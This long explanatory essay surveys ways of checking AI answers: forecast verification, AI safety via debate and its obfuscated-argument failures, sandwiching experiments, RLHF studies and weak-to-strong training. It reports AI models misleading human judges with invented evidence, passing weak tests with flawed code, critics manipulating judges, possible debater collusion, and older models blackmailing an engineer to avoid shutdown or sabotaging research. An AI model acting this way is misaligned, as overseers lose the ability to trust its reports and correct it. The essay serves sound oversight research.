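Weather agencies have scored their forecasts every day for decades, so they could test AI models quickly with the methods they already used. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based model is among the best in the world, put its own AI model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025. A physics-based model solves equations for how air and heat move. AIFS learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours, and it repeats that step to forecast days ahead. The Centre reported that AIFS beat the physics-based model by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which runs many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the outcome is.

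The Centre still runs the physics-based model, which has a finer grid, alongside AIFS. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere, produced by a system that combines observations with physics. AIFS's good record is therefore partly due to that system, and its forecasts might not be as good if that system were replaced.

AIFS runs four times a day and produces about 1,460 global forecasts a year. These forecasts are far from independent, but even one winter of them gives a much firmer comparison than the 99 questions that both the Metaculus Pros and the bots answered in the spring. If an update makes the model worse, the Centre's staff should notice within weeks.

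Hurricanes provide much less data. The 2025 Atlantic season had 13 named storms, and a five-day forecast can be scored only if the storm lasts that long. In preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, the average five-day track error was about 165 nautical miles for Google DeepMind's model and about 360 for the GFS, the main US physics-based model. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but it overstates the DeepMind model's advantage over the best alternatives because the GFS did unusually badly that year. The 2026 season ended on November 30, and the National Hurricane Center usually takes some months to complete its full verification.

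### Rare extremes and distant dates

A weather model can lower its average error by predicting near-normal conditions when the outcome is uncertain. This adds little error on most days but can miss a record storm badly. Extreme events are also scarce in the training data.

In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above from an AI weather model's training data, then tested the model on Category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

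This helps explain the forecast for Melissa. Such a forecast was new for the National Hurricane Center, but DeepMind had trained its model on nearly 5,000 past cyclones from around the world, and some had intensified just as violently. An overseer has less reason to trust the same model on a storm stronger than any on record, which a warming ocean could eventually produce, even if the model has done well on ordinary storms.

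Distance in time causes a similar problem. Small errors in the estimate of current conditions grow until, after about two weeks, a forecast of a particular day's weather is nearly worthless. Projections of the climate in 2060 concern averages under conditions that don't appear in any training data, so even thousands of accurate forecasts of next week's weather don't test them. These projections have to rest on physics and on how well climate models reproduce the past.

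Event forecasters are in the same position. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions with known answers are short-range. Some subjects are hard to predict even within a year. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

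In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. The typical superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the typical expert at about 6%. Three years later only 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups had done about equally well on them. Their track records therefore give no reason to prefer either figure for 2100.

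## Debate as a way to check part of an argument

When no track record can settle a question, an overseer can still examine an AI system's argument for its answer. The argument may be too long or technical to check in full. But if a second AI system searches it for mistakes and points to one, the overseer only has to decide which system is right about that point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a company's software, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A manager who could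 not follow the code can still check which version the company runs.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies the same idea to comparing AI systems on work that judges can't assess as a whole. The judges decide only whether one specific claim holds, which also makes them less likely to be swayed by style.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

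1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the one who said the most useful true thing.
5. One wins and the other loses, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Judges shouldn't end the debate as soon as they feel sure, because a judge who had forgotten about the passport would have felt sure after Bob's first answer.

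If Alice gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii, she loses. This rule keeps debates short, since the two systems follow one line of dispute and don't have to list everything relevant to every destination.

Irving and colleagues meant the game mainly for training. They hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," so that systems trained to win would learn to give honest answers, and could then answer questions without a debate. They acknowledge that they might be wrong, for instance because people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe. An overseer could also run a debate about one particular conclusion.

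Counting primes shows how much a weak judge can settle this way. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says 78,500. She has to state how many lie in each half of the range, and she says 41,538 and 36,962. The judge checks that these add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to the second. Alice then splits that half again. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of a trillion would take only about 40 splits.

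Irving and colleagues prove a general version. A judge limited to polynomial time can solve problems in P without help, and can check a single system's answers to problems in NP. By judging debates between perfect players, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

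### Questioning a single system

Computer scientists had been studying similar games since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In these, a weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of anything true, and a dishonest one must have almost no chance of convincing it of anything false.

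Suppose Ana can't taste any difference between two brands of cola, but Ben says he can. Ana tosses a coin in secret to choose a brand, pours it, and asks Ben which it is. If Ben is bluffing, he has a 50% chance of being right each time, so his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If he does it, Ana has excellent evidence that the colas taste different, even though she still can't taste the difference herself.

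By the early 1990s, researchers had shown that questioning a single prover can also settle every problem in PSPACE. But the general method turns the problem into equations about polynomials, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a company should release a model. Debate can work without this translation as long as a judge can rule on the last step.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adapts the theory to a person questioning a language model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Even occasional mistakes by the person can make checking take longer. If Ana mixes up the cups one time in ten, even a perfect taster has only a 12% chance of passing all 20 rounds. She therefore has to allow some wrong answers, which means she needs more rounds to catch a bluffer.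 Both rates also have to hold at every point in the conversation, because the model's answers influence what the person asks next.

### A false argument that nobody can fault

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that both players have unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions under rules like these. Many of the dishonest debaters' tricks had remedies. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement and ask the copy what it meant. But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the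 conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true." Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The debater then splits each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 plausible steps, exactly one of which is false, and even the person who built the argument may not know which.

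Ten random checks would find the false step about 1% of the time. A judge would have to check half of the argument to have an even chance of finding it. An audit would not help, because it estimates the share of wrong steps. That share is about 0.1% here, which would be an excellent error rate for a collection of separate answers, but the one false step makes this conclusion false.

The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. The two arguments look nearly identical to the judge, because any step the judge checks will hold in the sound argument and almost certainly hold in the unsound one.

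Another of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and claiming that there are no factors below X and none above it. An opponent who could reliably say which claim is wrong could use that ability to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find even when they exist. They saw no similar way for the honest debater to expose the problem in the physics questions.

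They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if a few flaws would not make its conclusion false. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument would be false only if at least 100 steps were wrong. If it were false, checking ten random steps would find an error at least about 65% of the time.

### True conclusions without steps

An honest system can also be unable to defend a true conclusion in debate if it reached that conclusion by intuition. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may feel that one approach will get messy. The feeling may be reliable, but it rests on past experience, which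 doesn't break down into steps.

An argument that a person could judge may exist but be useless in practice because it is too long for the AI system to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can happen even when the system's own reasoning is quite short.

Debate would work badly for conclusions like AlphaFold's predictions. The program doesn't produce an argument that a critic could challenge, but its track record gives biologists good reason to rely on many of its predictions. An overseer who accepted only what survives a debate would have to reject a lot of well-supported answers. When there is also no track record, a debate that ends with "I can't explain it in steps" doesn't help the overseer decide whether to trust the conclusion.

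### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to deal with obfuscated arguments by changing Bob's job. In their prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few steps. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each step is to be true and how the steps are related, instead of having to find the wrong step. Alice then picks a step and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that step until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, depending on whether she got its direction right.

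Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can still reject the conclusion by giving each step a 90% chance of being true and adding that exactly one is false. Alice can then pick a step and say that 90% is too low, and a person judges that step. She gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's inability to find the flaw no longer helps Alice, because she can't find it either.

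Alice can also gain when Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit the probabilities he gives to its parts, much as a trader can profit from inconsistent forecasts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep such gains small, on average, with limited extra computation. In their bound, this computation grows about eightfold with each step added to a split, so the splits have to be small.

However, Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose all ten steps are true and the conclusion depends on every one. Bob again says that each step has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on any step, so Alice can win very little by exposing him.

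The protocol must therefore assume that the argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, when each step has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. For ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion changes.

Arguments that add up many pieces of evidence do better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If there are 300 studies, 200 are favorable, and 50 of those, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. So ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 3,000 studies.

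An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. Three levels of ten-way splits cover an argument of 1,000 steps. If every step has to hold, ρ is 10 and the guaranteed reward is 1/10,000, which is too small to improve much on checking steps at random. If ρ is 4 at each level, the guaranteed reward is 1/256.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. The method is therefore useful only for stable arguments, but it is safe without stability in at least this sense: a dishonest Alice can't profit from an unstable argument. The stability requirement suits evidence about drugs better than mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker. Their guarantee applies to average rewards in training, so the judge may still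 be wrong in any particular debate.

The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

There is hardly any practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to act as prover and estimator on reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often produced steps that had little to do with its claim. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and what models learn from standard training, and don't consider the theory refuted. They also acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

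### Experiments with hidden information

Experiments on ordinary debate began with the 2018 paper, in which Irving and colleagues trained a simple program to recognize handwritten digits from six random pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4%. They then had two players argue for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, three each. One player always argued for the right digit, and neither could lie about a pixel. With those six pixels, the program's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

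Later experiments replaced the picture with a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a 2023 experiment with human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, in which human judges were right 84% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

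| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With a debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive by selecting the most convincing of several possible arguments. In debates, this made the model judges more accurate, because the side arguing for the truth benefited more, but with a single adviser it made them less accurate. An overseer who consults one chatbot is closer to the single-adviser case.

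These gains are large, but much of the benefit may have come from showing judges the right passage, since the debaters could quote the story and a tool confirmed that each quotation was real. That is useful when a document is too long to read, but the result doesn't show that debate helps someone who has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning.

### Where the gain vanished

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic. When the weaker models acting as judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone, though they still did better with debate than with a single adviser. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. They were much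 better at noticing a wrong choice in debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved programming and logic problems, a second instance of it criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from the critic as well as the solver. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges tended to summarize the criticism rather than check it.

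Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. An expanded account from June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and finds that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. This is awkward for a method meant for overseers much less capable than the systems they oversee.

They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing. Because the theory depends on following a dispute through many rounds to one decisive step, the experiment is mainly evidence for getting a second opinion.

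People may benefit from debate more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people across five experiments about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's answers, giving some votes more weight than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

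There were again two possible answers, so 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but an overseer would still be wrong about two times in five. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Training with a critic

The systems in these debates had no training in debate, except where researchers selected persuasive arguments. The original proposal was to train systems to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear success at improving judges' accuracy this way, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind tried it with more capable models.

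In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. When the judge graded solutions alone, its approval kept rising as the model learned to win it, but the solutions got worse after an early improvement. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's approval tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because someone without the answers can't tell when to stop training.

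The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw." In early trials with no length limit, critics won almost every time and the training collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room for the explanation an overseer may need to understand a subtle mistake.

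Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that, even in theory, debate works only if both systems are trying as hard as they can to win. Two copies of a system that already aimed to mislead its overseer could cooperate instead. Both might detect a serious flaw but argue at length about something else, and the debate would look thorough to the judge.

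## Whether reliability carries over from checkable to uncheckable questions

The main empirical dispute about trusting AI is whether a system that is right on questions people can check is also right on questions they can't. Nobody can directly measure accuracy on uncheckable questions, so much of the evidence comes from experiments that imitate them. Researchers take questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the people or programs supervising the system, and score the result afterward.

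### Non-experts between a model and the experts

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get good medical advice from a language model trained on a lot of research and nonsense. They can question the model or retrain it, but they can't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Once they are satisfied, doctors judge the advice. If it is bad, the non-experts try another method. The goal is to find a method dependable enough to work the first time, without doctors to check the advice.

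Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, and an answer key stood in for the experts. Some were exam questions from the MMLU collection. The others, from the QuALITY collection, were about stories of around 5,000 words, and people had five minutes for each, too little time to read the whole story.

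| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did clearly better than the model alone or people alone. The experiment was small, with results from four people on each task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help. After each question, participants also saw the correct answer, which a real overseer wouldn't see, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They were also overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

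### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

These results seemed to show that people caught a model's mistakes by questioning it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, re-examined the transcripts to check whether they had.

On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Bowman's team found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain arose because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

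A rough calculation shows that people could produce a result like the one Bowman and colleagues reported without catching a single mistake by the model. Suppose each person knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score about 57% alone, which matches the actual result. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model got 57% of those questions right, the same as its overall score, they would score between 75% and 76% together. The actual figure was 75.4%. The estimate is a little high, because the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard.

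This strategy is a sensible way to pass an exam, but it isn't oversight, because nobody checks the model's answers. The gain depends on people knowing things the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models improve. On a question that no person can answer, people using this strategy simply defer to the model.

The transcripts don't settle the matter, because people probably talk to a model for longer when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern even if the talking helped. The story questions showed no such pattern, presumably because people can't already know the answers to questions about a story they haven't read. Participants often checked the model by asking for a quotation and then searching the story for it, but this requires a text to search. Much of the benefit in the debate experiments with hidden stories also depended on having one.

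### Sixteen hours of research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with an OpenAI model before answering. The model on its own was right 75% of the time and the people using it 69%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not statistically different from the model's score. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, adds that seeing both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong.

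The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they stated a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, revised the probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

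GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After about sixteen hours of research each, the people without a list were right on 74% and those with one on 73%. The lists were not very good. For the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many explained that they had found no evidence against it. One participant, who then answered incorrectly, reported finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

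Some increase in confidence is reasonable, though. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose half of all wrong answers without casting doubt on any right ones. Finding nothing should then raise the chance to about 86%. If research exposes only one wrong answer in ten, finding nothing should raise it to about 77%. The participants ended up no more accurate than GPT-4, so their searches can't have corrected many of its mistakes on balance, and a search that found nothing should have raised their confidence only slightly.

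Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to simple methods and tell us little about stronger ones such as debate. But they point out that in many experiments on those stronger methods, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply trusted it could do no better than chance. A real adviser is usually right, so it is much harder to do better than a judge who simply trusts it.

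People added even less to the accuracy of a newer model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues put questions from nine sources to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.3% when the researchers chose between the model's answer and the people's based on how confident each was. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in finding those questions because it was about the same for right and wrong answers.

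Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two best guesses, with explanations, on the questions where it was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the suggestions were wrong, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting a question into parts and sending people the uncertain ones helped with looking up facts and with long stories, but failed at detecting deception. The parts tended to be about what was said in a conversation, and none covered whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

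### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In all these experiments, the researchers used a finished model and didn't train it on the participants' verdicts. Developers do something close to training on verdicts when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers the second one rates highly.

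In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects accuracy and human judgment. They trained small models to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

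After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. To see whether the wrong answers had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points.

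The trained model used selective or invented evidence to defend wrong answers about stories. Its programs became harder to read, and they passed the few simple tests that a judge was likely to write while still failing on other inputs. No one had intended to teach it any of this. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The detector had almost perfectly identified a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on this one.

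These were small models, the judges were in a hurry, and the training reward for programs depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. When a full set of tests exists, a careful developer can do better by rewarding only programs that pass them all. Strategic advice has no such tests, so the developer may have only somebody's opinion of the advice to base the reward on. The same model could then learn to write correct programs but give strategic advice that is convincing whether or not it is right, and we couldn't use its record on programs to judge its advice.

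### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer might avoid this problem by training a model only on questions that people can grade correctly, and hoping that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. For example, a model might train on planning problems with three steps and then be tested on problems with five.

Reliability carries over to some extent. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training only on easy problems improved results on hard ones with nearly every method tested, in line with a 2024 result by Sun and colleagues. But when the test problems required the same procedure in a different form, such as words instead of code, the benefit was close to zero or negative. A two-stage training method recovered much of the benefit.

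The size of the gap in difficulty also matters. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on some levels and tested them on others. The benefits of training carried over less when the levels were further apart. This held for models of different sizes and from different developers. So if people can grade questions only up to level five, success at level five is decent evidence about level six but poor evidence about level ten.

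Unfortunately, the questions an overseer most wants help with tend to be much harder to judge than checkable questions, and very different in kind. For example, a plan for making AI safe is harder to judge than a planning puzzle and differs from it in more than the number of steps.

### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

Another approach trains on the hard questions themselves and accepts that some of the labels will be wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this with a weak AI model in the part of the human supervisor and a stronger one in the part of the system that people can't fully check. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

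1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let it label new questions, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train the same large model on correct answers instead, to see how well it could have done. This score is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

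If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0. A small gain can still produce a high PGR. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a student at 61.9% has a PGR of 0.95, even though it beats its supervisor by only 1.9 points.

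A large student model can outperform the weaker supervisor model whose labels it learns from. The student already knows a lot from its general training, so the labels may mostly indicate which task it should do. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, they fit no pattern, and the rule behind the correct labels is easier to learn. Consistent mistakes, such as labeling every long email as spam, are more dangerous because the student can learn them too. Burns and colleagues added a training term that increases the student's confidence in its own predictions, so that it would depart from the supervisor's labels more readily. In their best-known result, GPT-4 learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

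Two papers from 2025 were less encouraging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested supervisors that labeled material unlike their training data, much as people would in an unfamiliar field. The material was photographs degraded in 19 ways, and in 11 of them the student did worse than its weak supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* proves, for its own mathematical model of the problem, that training on weak labels need not lead to the right answers. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

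Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a large jump in scores in 2026. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that automating such research is already practical.

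A PGR of 0.97 means that bad labels did almost no harm, but this result may not hold generally, because it comes from a small student model, with about four billion parameters, and a single chat dataset. Calculating a PGR also requires the correct answers, so a research team that tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest PGR has used those answers to choose it. For an uncheckable question, the team would have to choose a method without them, and the 2025 results show how badly a method can do on new material.

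### Does good behavior carry over?

An overseer who relies on a system's honesty as well as its skill needs to know how far that honesty extends beyond the situations the developer trained on. Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about this. Some of its older models would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotage research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

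The model's rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15% after it was shown about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient method used examples that looked quite different from the test. In these examples, a person with an ethical problem asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much material resembling the test. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its draft to fit the constitution better, misbehavior went back up to 19%.

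Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test was inefficient and, worse, improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Its main effect was therefore to make the test less informative. An overseer who saw only the test would have concluded that the model was now safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained after Anthropic changed its methods.

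Fixes for AI faults can carry over well when people can measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train out ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models more than four times as large. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because a benchmark exists for each. They contrast these faults with tasks where only human judgment can decide whether a fix has worked, and where an automated researcher's errors could pass unnoticed.

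Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic at the end of the year, is more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Some of their methods carried over and others didn't, and they needed tests outside the training material to tell which. They also say they don't fully understand why the successful methods work, so it would be rash to assume the same success with a new model or a new kind of question.

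Training examples alone don't determine how a model will behave in other situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents, each about a different set of intended values, then gave both models identical alignment training as the final stage. The models ended up with different values, although anyone who had inspected only the final stage would have expected them to behave alike.

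### Answers that nobody can hide

A system that shapes its answers to satisfy a checker can give the same answers as an honest system on every question where the checker is right, so correct answers alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

In sandwiching, non-experts use an AI system to answer questions, and experts then check the answers. This can partly distinguish a system that gives correct answers from one that gives answers its evaluators will accept. The experts will catch a system that tells non-experts whatever non-experts will accept, but not one that tells experts what experts will accept. To catch the second kind, researchers would need someone who knows better than the experts, a proof, or an experiment. They can't use sandwiching on questions nobody can answer yet, because they have no answer to withhold from the non-experts.

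Weak-to-strong experiments have a related weakness. They probably make the problem look easier than it is, because a large language model has usually read a lot of human writing about the kind of question in the test. Even poor labels may be enough to bring out that knowledge, but the model has no such knowledge to draw on for questions that no person has ever answered.

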